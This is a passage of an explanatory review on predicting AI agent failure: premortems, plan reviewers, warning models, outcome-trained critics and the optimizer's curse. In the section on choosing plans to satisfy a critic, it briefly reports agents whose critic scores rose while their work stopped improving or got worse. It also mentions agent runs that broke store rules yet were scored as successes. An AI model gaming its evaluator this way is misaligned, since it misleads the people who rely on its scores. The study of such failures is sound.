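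EFCOG's records from the Savannah River nuclear site cover many more projects. In 39 premortems, which typically took about three hours each, teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 74% came from premortems and the rest from later reviews of each activity. That comparison favors the premortem because it came first and could collect the obvious risks. EFCOG counted the risks and graded their seriousness but did not check how many came to pass.

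Only the Michigan Tech experiment with cadets, *Premortem light* (2016), measured how well people carried out their plans. In small teams, 48 members of the university's officer training program did six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, became fixated less often and made significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is good evidence that a premortem can improve the work, at least on short physical tasks, but it doesn't show whether the cadets could tell which challenges they were going to fail.

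### Checking an agent's plan against past errors

An agent working alone has no colleagues to offend, so it doesn't need a premortem to speak up. It might still benefit from a prompt to use knowledge it left out of its plan, as GPT-5.4 and Claude did when Lu and colleagues told them to check their recipes for hazards. An earlier method, *Devil's Advocate* (2024), had an agent prepare alternatives before each action, so that it could go back and try one if its first choice was wrong.

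Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, gave a plan's reviewer a list of errors that had ruined earlier runs. To build the list, they had an agent based on GPT-4.1 attempt 100 factual questions three times each. They kept the 32 it answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, because comparing those runs could show what made the difference. Gemini 3 Pro compared the runs and wrote 68 diagnoses of errors that a better plan could have avoided.

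A model merged the diagnoses into four types, and the researchers dropped one that concerned the wording of individual searches. The other three were failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing the wrong tool, and relying on search summaries without reading the pages. One question, for example, asked about an actor who had been in *Sleepy Hollow* and the last six Harry Potter films. The agent found Michael Gambon in the successful runs, but in a failed run it chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of the six Harry Potter films.

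When the agent writes a plan for a new task, a separate copy of the model compares the plan with the list. This reviewer either passes the plan or flags up to two critical errors and revises it before the agent continues. If the agent gets stuck, it can request a new plan, which the reviewer also checks.

In one run, the agent spent 14 steps looking for a symbol on a website that no longer existed. It then planned to retrieve a picture of the page from an internet archive. The reviewer pointed out that the agent's browsing tool couldn't fetch images and suggested reading the archived page's source code instead. The agent found the answer three steps later.

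Wang, Cao and colleagues tested the method on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1.

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved, out of 165 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 76 | 46% |
| PreFlect without the error list | 83 | 50% |
| PreFlect without new plans when stuck | 85 | 52% |
| Full PreFlect | 96 | 58% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect raised the success rate from 50% to 59%. On 100 short factual questions, it raised the number of correct answers from 72 to 83 with GPT-4.1 and from 76 to 81 with Gemini. An older self-criticism method also reached 81 with Gemini. On GAIA, PreFlect added 18% to the cost with GPT-4.1.

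The version without the error list is the closest to an ordinary premortem, because the reviewer has to think of possible problems unaided. It solved only seven more tasks than the original agent, which could easily be luck. Adding the list brought another 13. The list may have helped because it drew on past cases, as the outside view does. But it contained kinds of error and not their frequency, so the reviewer could use it to look for problems but not to estimate how likely the plan was to fail.

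The reviewer flagged 74% of the plans. Wang, Cao and colleagues did not report how often the flags were right, but some were probably false alarms. The original agent failed on 54% of the tasks, so if each task had needed only one plan, at least 20 of every 74 flagged plans would have worked without changes. This is only a rough guide because the agent often wrote several plans per task. A false alarm does little harm if the revised plan also works, so a reviewer can improve an agent's results without being good at telling which plans will fail.

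### Warnings during the work

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict problems a few steps ahead. Before each action, the agent sends this model the action it proposes to take. If the model predicts no problem, it outputs nothing and the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it describes the likely failure, and the agent chooses its action again.

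The training data came from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which attempted each training task three times. Another copy of Claude compared failed runs with successful ones, found the steps where the failed runs went wrong, and wrote a warning for each. Its input included how the runs had ended, so the researchers told it to base each warning only on what the agent could have observed by that step. They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to produce these warnings, then trained it further by rewarding it when the agent completed the task.

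The tests used new variations of simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and 165 tasks on working websites (WebArena-Lite).

| Help for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Record of the most similar solved task | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Advice from a trained model before starting | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| Warnings, after the first stage of training | 71.4% | 75.0% |
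| Warnings, after both stages | 78.9% | 80.4% |

After the first stage of training, the warnings were hardly better than advice given before the task began, or even than the record of a single similar success. The second stage improved them more. On ScienceWorld, the researchers also gave the advice model the second stage of training, and it improved but still did worse than the warning model. The fully trained warning model also helped agents built on four other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

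The value of the guidance seemed to come from the warnings. In a preliminary experiment on ScienceWorld, an agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when it received a model's comments on every action. When it received only the comments that predicted a problem, it succeeded 65.2% of the time and needed about a quarter fewer calls. It did clearly worse when it received only the other comments.

However, a warning from such a model doesn't show that the run will probably fail, because the frequency of warnings depends on how researchers balanced the training data, even when the tasks are equally dangerous. In the original data, safe steps greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, and a model trained on those data warned the agent at only 3% of steps in ScienceWorld. With equal numbers of each, it warned at 26% of steps, and the agent's success rate was about five points higher. With twice as many dangerous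 steps as safe ones, it warned at 47% of steps, and success fell slightly.

The model is also specialized, because Wang, Ding and colleagues trained it on tasks from the same environments as the test. It would have to learn from new failures before it could help with different work. Their experiment, like PreFlect's, shows that anticipating failure can improve results, but neither tested whether the agents became better at predicting those results.

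### Better judgment or just more pessimism?

Kaddour and colleagues tested this by giving some of their reviewers different instructions. Ordinary reviewers read a finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. Bug-finding reviewers first had to look for "edge cases, failure modes, gaps" and report what they found. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make an identifier available in search results on the book site Open Library. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct because the one-line addition looked right. A bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out.

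If a reviewer's forecasts fall as much for patches that work as for patches that fail, the drop doesn't show better judgment. Let *p* be the share of patches that work, *a* the average drop in their forecasts, and *b* the average drop for patches that fail. Overconfidence then falls by *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, but the gap between the average forecasts for working and failed patches grows by only *b* − *a*.

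For Claude Opus 4.5, 27% of patches worked. The bug-finding instructions lowered its forecasts by an average of 8 points for those patches and 16 points for the rest. This reduced its overconfidence by 0.27 × 8 + 0.73 × 16 = 14 points and widened the gap between its average forecasts for working and failing patches by 8 points. A uniform 14-point drop would have reduced overconfidence just as much without improving discrimination.

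In the table, the first figure in each of the last three columns is for ordinary reviewers and the second is for bug-finding reviewers.

| Model | Average drop, working patches | Average drop, failed patches | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.51 |
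| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.26 |

All three models became better calibrated after looking for bugs, but GPT lowered its forecasts by almost the same amount for good and bad patches. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts based on its track record had already reduced the calibration error to 0.01, so looking for bugs gave GPT no benefit beyond what that correction could provide.

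Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for the patches that failed than for those that succeeded, which suggests that they found some real problems. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Claude's AUROC of 0.64 was also no higher than when it forecast before any work had begun. Looking for bugs may only have undone the harm that seeing a plausible patch did to the forecasts.

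The bug-finding instructions also raised the average number of steps reviewers took per patch from 13 to 23, and the cost from $0.23 to $0.52. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra time spent reading code, and Kaddour and colleagues did not test ordinary reviewers with the same number of steps.

Even after the improvement, all three models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who gave every patch the model's success rate (0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude). But both that forecaster and the rescaling need a record of outcomes. Someone without one could use the bug-finding instructions to reduce overconfidence, but they wouldn't know whether they had reduced it by the right amount.

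The bug-finding exercise resembles a premortem, but the reviewers inspected finished code and were not told to assume that it had failed. A plan gives a reviewer less to check, so a real premortem might produce more general worries and fewer specific faults. Researchers could test this by having an agent forecast its chance of success before and after a premortem, then carry out the plan unchanged. If the agent repaired the plan first, the outcome would not show whether its doubts about the original were right.

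## Can a critic learn to judge plans from recorded outcomes?

A critic trained on recorded outcomes can learn how often an agent succeeds and which tasks the agent tends to fail. It learns much less about which of several attempts at the same task will fail, and it is much less accurate on unfamiliar work. Most of these critics score partial or finished runs, but a few judge proposals before any work begins. One of those few picked the better of two research ideas more often than human experts did.

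### Turning finished runs into training examples

Researchers train a critic by pairing each plan or partial run in a record with how the run ended, so nobody has to mark individual steps as right or wrong. If an agent fails after 30 steps, the run provides 30 examples, one for each point it reached, all labeled 0 for failure. Some of those steps may have been sensible. With enough runs, labeling them as failures does little harm, because the same steps also appear in runs that succeeded, and the critic learns how often success followed them.

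But those 30 examples share a single outcome. A record of 100 such runs therefore contains 3,000 examples but only 100 outcomes, which gives a critic much less evidence than 3,000 independent examples would.

The label also depends on the agent that did the work. A sound plan gets a 0 if the agent abandoned it halfway, as the agents in Oota and colleagues' study often did. The critic therefore learns how likely a particular agent is to succeed with a plan, and its estimates go out of date when a different agent takes over.

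### Why squared error rewards honest probabilities

During training, the critic receives a reward for each forecast. Let *p* be the true chance of success given everything the critic can see, *c* the probability it states, and *Y* the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A common choice of reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. The critic doesn't know *Y* in advance, so its expected penalty is:

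*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the critic's forecast, and the term before it is zero only if *c* = *p*, so forecasting the true probability gives the highest expected reward. If the true probability is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% raises that by 0.36, to 0.57.

Absolute error doesn't have this property. Its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is 0.3 + 0.4*c* for a task with a 30% chance of success. That is smallest when *c* is zero, so a critic trained to minimize absolute error would do best by giving the task no chance of success.

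A calibrated probability can still be uninformative. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 40% of the time and the other half never succeed. A critic that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by predicting 20% for every task, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. Telling them apart lowers the error to 0.12. A critic that starts out predicting 90% for every task has an error of 0.65, so learning the base rate reduces its error by 0.49, and learning to tell the tasks apart reduces it by only another 0.04. A large drop in squared error after training may therefore come almost entirely from better calibration.

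### Teaching an agent to forecast its own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used this kind of reward to train small Qwen2.5 models that acted as both agent and critic. After each action, the model output a probability that it would eventually complete the task. The tasks were chores in a simulated household (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

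In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from recorded runs. The table shows the AUROC of its step-by-step forecasts on other recorded runs, alongside that of a simple rule that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

| Tasks | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those two clues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
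| Household | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The simple rule beat the trained model on two of the three sets. It worked because failed runs tend to be longer. If every successful run ends after 10 steps and every failed run after 50, a rule that just lowers the predicted chance of success with each step has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives the same forecast for every run at step 5, when there might still be time to act.

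When Hathidara removed what the two clues could predict, the trained model's forecasts still ranked steps better than chance, while the untrained model's were close to guessing (0.48 to 0.53). Training had therefore taught the model something besides the step number. The shopping figures are less certain than the others because they are based on only about 20 successes.

The untrained model already contained some of this information. Greater uncertainty about which word to write next predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81, but the model's stated confidence hardly reflected that uncertainty.

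Squared error was not essential for ranking. On the shopping tasks, Hathidara compared six rewards for confidence, including absolute error and one that considered only the order of the forecasts. All six led to AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward. These results are consistent with the derivation, which is about calibration. Absolute error pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%, but they can still be in the right order.

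### Which tasks, or which attempts?

In a second experiment, the 7-billion-parameter agent practiced on live household tasks, making six attempts at each. There were four versions of its training, each combining squared error with an adjustment that affected how spread out the forecasts were or how much successes counted.

The agent completed about 20% of the test tasks, but only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were roughly four times as long. After training, the critic's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, its expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and its Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

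Forecasting the same probability at every step would have done about as well as the trained agents. Between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, depending on the version, and a constant forecast at that rate gets a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from learning the base rate. Over the first three steps of each run, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.15 to 0.16 a constant forecast would get.

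To find out what else the agents had learned, Hathidara calculated the AUROC for different comparisons, again using the first three steps.

| Comparison | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Different tasks, by average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

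The measure in the first row improved for all four versions, while the one in the last row showed no reliable change. Hathidara had chosen the same-task comparison as the main test in advance, and none of the four versions passed it. But only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed results both before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Training mainly helped the agent recognize difficult tasks earlier. It raised the AUROC after the first action, before the agent had received any feedback on what it had done, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate test of 64 tasks, the untrained agent's single most likely estimate after the first action was exactly 50% on every task.

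Whether training helps depends on the decision being made. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. But training didn't help with choosing which tasks to attempt. Someone who attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest confidence after a few steps would have succeeded on 36% of them with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

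### Is it just a learned base rate?

A single base rate explains most of the improvement in calibration, but it can't explain how the agent ranks tasks. To rank them, the agent had to learn something like a separate base rate for each kind of task. This is close to what a person does in reference class forecasting, except that the agent picks the reference class itself and nobody can inspect its choice.

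A table of past success rates by type of chore might rank the tasks just as well and would take almost no effort to make. Hathidara's baselines didn't include one, so the experiment can't show how much the training added beyond what a table provides. A table would also be easier to combine with newer results when someone updates the agent.

Knowing which tasks usually fail helps someone decide what to delegate. Deciding whether to abandon an attempt requires signs that it is going worse than other attempts at the same task, and the household agent didn't get better at detecting those signs.

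The text games may be an exception. For tasks that had mixed results both before and after training, the same-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But the trained agent may also have stated a confidence more often in its early steps, and a control experiment couldn't separate this from better judgment. Across all the games with mixed results, the AUROC over the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51. In the broad comparison of successful and failed runs, a 14-billion-parameter household agent improved from 0.70 to 0.73, which was within the margin of error.

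### Training on budgets

The agents that Lin and colleagues tested underestimated how much of their budget they would need. The researchers tested whether training could correct this by showing Qwen2.5-7B correct answers to the same turn-by-turn questions about Sokoban puzzles, then rewarding it for accurate forecasts of its own.

Training on the examples alone raised the model's accuracy at predicting whether a run could succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges for remaining tokens improved less. Before training, 10.5% of them contained the true figure, and after both stages 47% did. Using wider ranges in the examples raised this above 90%, but the midpoint was then typically wrong by 170%. When Lin and colleagues trained the model with rewards alone, it either labelled every puzzle impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

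The 90% figure could partly reflect a base rate. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, solved only 7% of its Sokoban puzzles, so always answering "impossible" would have been right for 93% of its runs. After similar training, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 79% of Sokoban cases, yet none of its ranges for successful runs contained the true figure.

The result for the simulated business is more convincing because Lin and colleagues designed its questions so that about half of the targets were reachable. The trained Qwen model was right on 85% of these questions, and 78.5% of its ranges contained the true figure.

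Little of this carried over to other kinds of task. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on search questions, or the reverse, kept 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models kept the answer format but had to relearn the budgets for each kind of task.

### Stopping early

Even untrained forecasts can save money if someone acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the agent judged success impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it wrongly judged success impossible at 6.6% of the points it reached in successful runs, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which would have saved the least.

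Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs that each use the same number of tokens. If stopping early halves the tokens used by the failed runs but loses three successes, the agent completes 47 tasks with the tokens of about 75 full runs. Each success then takes about 1.6 runs' worth of tokens instead of 2. This is a good trade when the lost tasks can be tried again, but a poor one when completing each task matters more than the tokens it uses.

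The real savings would be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the tokens an agent uses to forecast at every turn. The savings also depend on the length of the work, and stopping early saved almost nothing on the short search runs.

### Warnings from partial runs

A critic that reads runs as they happen can be a small neural network instead of a language model. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one on records of more than 62,000 runs from four benchmarks, covering web browsing, customer service, work with supplied skills, and command-line tasks. A program summarizes each step, including the action, the tool and the result, and the network updates its estimate of the risk of failure.

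The researchers trained separate versions to predict failure within different numbers of steps. A version that predicts failure within three steps treats the early part of a failed run as safe, while one that predicts eventual failure treats the whole run as dangerous. They set the alarm threshold using a separate set of runs, so that about 10% of successful runs would cross it.

Averaged over these versions, the system warned of 56% of failed runs in web browsing and 93% in customer service before the runs ended. In customer service, the three-step version caught nearly every failure, but on average only 17% of the run remained when it gave the warning. The version for eventual failure caught 88% of failures, with an average of 55% of the run remaining. The system gave false alarms in 11% to 13% of successful customer service runs, somewhat more than intended.

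A language model without training for this task did much worse. Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro predict whether each of 200 partial runs would fail within three steps. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds. On command-line tasks, the model scored 0.11, compared with 0.56 for the trained network and 0.07 for guessing.

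An alarm is more likely to be right when the agent fails often. On the command-line tasks, about two-thirds of runs failed. The version that predicts eventual failure caught 88% of the failed runs and raised false alarms in 11% of the successful ones, so about 94% of its alarms were right. With the same error rates on an agent that fails only 10% of the time, fewer than half of its alarms would be right.

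The tests also gave the system an advantage, because every task in them had appeared in training. The command-line records contain nearly 400 runs for each of 89 tasks, enough to learn which tasks usually fail. Some of the warnings may therefore depend on recognizing a difficult task, as Hathidara's household agent did. Huang and colleagues note that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

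The labels a critic learns from can also be wrong. Among 265 customer-service runs that the benchmark counted as successful, Huang and colleagues found 21 that broke a store rule, such as one about when an agent may change an order. A critic trained on the benchmark's verdicts would learn to treat those runs as good.

### Learning from what happened to the code

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 152,000 pieces of work that agents had done for users of the coding platform OpenHands. For 4% of them, the researchers could measure how much of the agent's code remained in the final version of the project.

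Because there were so few outcomes, the critic learned to predict both the outcome and 24 other signs, most of them signs of trouble, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user. A language model had marked all the work for these signs.

Critics trained only on benchmark runs had AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes, no better than guessing. The best critic trained on real work reached 0.69. So a critic can learn to predict which code will pass the tests without learning to predict which code people will keep.

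Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether critics could pick a successful attempt from several at the same software repair. They used 148 repairs that agents sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Choosing at random succeeded 58% of the time. The best critic chose a successful attempt 73% of the time when given four from a mixture of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

This looks like the ability that Hathidara's household agent lacked, and a finished attempt gives a critic much more information than a plan. But when all four attempts came from the same model, the critic beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Much of its success with the mixture may have come from recognizing which model made each attempt and favoring the model with the higher success rate, which is another base rate.

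A version of the critic trained with squared error to predict what fraction of the code would remain did worse than random choice, picking a successful attempt from eight only 46% of the time. The derivation shows that an honest forecast would earn the highest reward, but not that training will produce a critic able to make one.

### Choosing between research ideas

All of these critics judge work that an agent has already started. Wen, Si and colleagues came closer to judging a plan in advance in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and recorded which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They left the results out of the descriptions of the ideas.

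After training on 6,000 pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 with a search tool for older papers chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, up from about 51% before training. At least one idea in each test pair was newer than the model's training data. When the model was trained to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy was only 48%, perhaps because it was learning from its own poor explanations.

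When a model has to choose between two ideas with the same goal, knowing that the goal is difficult doesn't help it. But this method measures only how well the model can tell which idea is better. The model could choose correctly every time without knowing whether either idea was worth trying.

To compare with human judgment, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and assigned five to each of five topics. The recruits judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

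| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

The scoring was stricter for the model, which had to choose the same idea again after the two swapped places. The best experts also had an advantage, because the researchers identified them using these same 45 pairs. But with only 45 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so its lead over the best experts means little. Its larger lead over the majority could also be partly luck.

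Published papers usually report that the new method won, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model propose 289 features that might bias the system, such as how specialized an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when the losing idea did. The system relied on such features to some extent, but they don't explain most of its success.

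Unpublished ideas are a better test, since papers rarely report ideas that failed completely. Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas from Si and colleagues' project, in which expert reviewers' ratings had hardly predicted what would work. They compared each idea with an existing method and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the better method in 21 of them, or 64%. This result is encouraging but weak, because random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and a rule that always chose the existing method could also score above 50% if most of the new ideas failed.

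### Smaller models and other fields

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing. It chose correctly 77% of the time, while GPT-5 without this training scored 61%. Like Wen's team, they counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea when the order of the pair was swapped. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, while picking one idea at random and keeping it for both would score 50%.

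On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same trained model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. It scored 63% on the test pairs Wen's team had collected, and another version reached 67%, below the 77% of Wen's own system. So the models had learned something that carried over to new papers, but they lost their advantage over GPT-5 in new fields.

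The version that did best on Wen's pairs increasingly gave superficial explanations, such as that an idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

### Predicting what a program will do

A program is a fully detailed plan, so critics can judge it before anyone spends hours running it. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a report on a dataset and asked which of two machine-learning solutions would work better. The models reached 61.5% accuracy across 18,438 pairs.

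In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a critic to predict what a program would print, including error messages and the program's final score. The critic has 4 billion parameters and learned from nearly 500,000 programs that agents had written for 17 machine-learning tasks. The table shows how it did on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks.

| Method | Correct type of error, or none | Score predicted within 5% |
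|---|---|---|
| Most common result for the task | 34% | 55% |
| Result of the most similar past program | 41% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, untrained | 57% | 19% |
| Trained critic | 86% | 78% |

The first row is a base rate, so this is one of the few experiments that measure how much a critic adds to a base rate. The base rate predicted scores correctly more than half the time and was far more accurate than the untrained language model. It was much less useful for predicting errors, because one wrong line can crash a program that is nearly identical to one that works. The trained critic identified all the syntax errors, which are visible in the code, but it was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

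The critic's predictions were also right more often when it was more confident. Ko and colleagues used this to decide which programs an agent needed to run. The agent relied on the critic's confident predictions and ran only the programs with less confident predictions or those that seemed likely to set a new best score. It spent 30% to 40% less time running code, and the final results were about as good.

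On three tasks absent from its training, the critic predicted the printed output correctly 53% of the time, compared with 42% for DeepSeek. On familiar tasks, the figures were 78% and 41%. About two-thirds of the critic's lead on familiar tasks therefore depended on having seen many other programs for the same task.

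## What happens when plans are chosen to satisfy the critic?

If an agent always picks the plan that a critic scores highest, that plan will usually turn out worse than its score suggests, even if the critic is right on average. Training an agent to earn higher scores can do more damage. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, scores kept rising while the work stopped improving or got worse.

### Why the top score is too high

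*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why decision makers who pick the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment. Suppose a critic scores ten plans that each have a 40% chance of success, and its errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest score will average about 55%, roughly 15 points too high, because the top-scoring plan is the one with the most favorable error. The overestimate would average 8.5 points with three plans and about 20 with thirty.

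The problem shrinks when some plans really are better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals the standard deviation of the errors (10 points here), the top-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time, and its score is 5.4 points too high on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 2.2 points.

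The remedy is to pull each score toward the average of the reference class before choosing. If *m* is the class average, *τ* the standard deviation of the plans' true chances of success, and *σ* the standard deviation of the critic's errors, then:

corrected score = *m* + *k* × (score − *m*), where *k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's formula for book sales. The table shows the results for ten plans when *σ* is 10 points and both the true chances and the errors follow bell curves.

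| Standard deviation of true chances | *k* | Average overestimate of the top plan | Top plan's average advantage over the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 15 points | 0 points |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 14 points | 3 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 11 points | 11 points |
| 20 points | 0.8 | 7 points | 28 points |

In the first row, the plans are all equally good, so the correction replaces every score with the class average. In the third row, the correction lowers a score of 70% to 55% in a class that averages 40%.

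Using the formula requires knowing the class average, how much the plans differ, and how large the critic's errors are. Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of Smith and Winkler's argument, object that these inputs are also estimates, so the correction could add new errors that hide the old ones. A record of how past plans turned out partly addresses this objection, because it can be used to estimate *k*. If plans that scored 20 points above average succeeded 10 percentage points more often than average, *k* is about 0.5. This estimate still depends on choosing the right class.

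*k* is often small in practice. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly tested new versions of an AI prompt and kept the best. The winners' measured gains added up to 29.4%, but the noise in each measurement was larger than the real differences between versions. The correction therefore more than halved each winner's distance from the average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that some standard methods correct too much, and that the best method depends on whether the aim is to pick the best option or to estimate its value.

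The correction changes the order of the plans only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the class average is 40% and *τ* is 10 points. An unfamiliar plan scores 65% with a typical error of 10 points, and a familiar one scores 60% with a typical error of 5. Their corrected scores are 52.5% and 56%, so the familiar plan is the better choice. Without a correction, unreliable scores are overrepresented at the top of a ranking. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of small schools, whose averages depend more on luck. In Pennsylvania, six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected from their share of all schools.

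### Rejected plans leave no outcomes

When a critic decides which plans go ahead, the record includes outcomes only for the plans it approves. Suppose it approves 40 of 100 plans, and 28 of them succeed. This 70% success rate isn't enough to judge the critic, because nobody knows how the other 60 plans would have done. The critic may have found every good plan, if the rest would all have failed, or done worse than choosing at random, if they would all have succeeded.

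Running 12 of the rejected plans, chosen at random, gives a rough estimate of how many would have succeeded. If 6 succeed, about 30 of the 60 rejected plans would probably have succeeded, so the critic approved only 28 of about 58 good plans. The base rate for all plans is then about 58%, and an estimate based only on the approved plans would be 12 points too high. The critic is still slightly selective, because 70% of its approved plans succeed, against 50% of its rejected ones. But with only 12 trials, the number of good plans rejected could be anywhere from about 15 to 45.

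Rejecting the 60 plans lost 30 good ones but also prevented about 30 failures, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the rejections made no difference overall. Running all 60 would have been better if the good from a success outweighs the harm from a failure.

Courts, lenders and hospitals have the same problem, which researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. It also cites evidence that testing a credit-scoring program only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for applicants in general. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), statisticians described a similar bias in medicine in 1983, which arises when only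 patients whom doctors select for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis.

Lenders sometimes estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by extrapolating from approved applicants or giving more weight to those who resemble rejected ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several such methods. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision makers knew. This can happen when a critic uses a fixed cutoff. If it rejects every plan that scores below 60%, the record contains no low-scoring plans to give more weight to, so any estimate of how such plans would have turned out depends on an assumption.

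Random trials avoid that assumption, but the money and time they take depend on the work. Twelve software repairs like those in Smékal's experiment might cost about $12 in total, while twelve research projects like those in Si and colleagues' study would take over 1,200 hours. The trials that succeed offset some of this. Some rejected plans are too dangerous to try, such as one that might delete customers' data. Someone could run such a plan on a copy of the data or leave it out, but the estimate doesn't cover plans that are left out.

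Running a larger share of the rejected plans near the cutoff than of the hopeless-looking ones can save resources, as long as each plan's chance of being run is known. Suppose 20 of the rejected plans narrowly missed approval and 40 scored much lower. Someone runs 8 plans from the first group and 5 succeed, then runs 4 from the second and 1 succeeds. Each success in the first group represents 2.5 plans and each in the second represents 10, so the estimate is 5 × 2.5 + 1 × 10, or about 22 good plans rejected. However, nearly half of this estimate comes from a single run.

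### Training an agent against its critic

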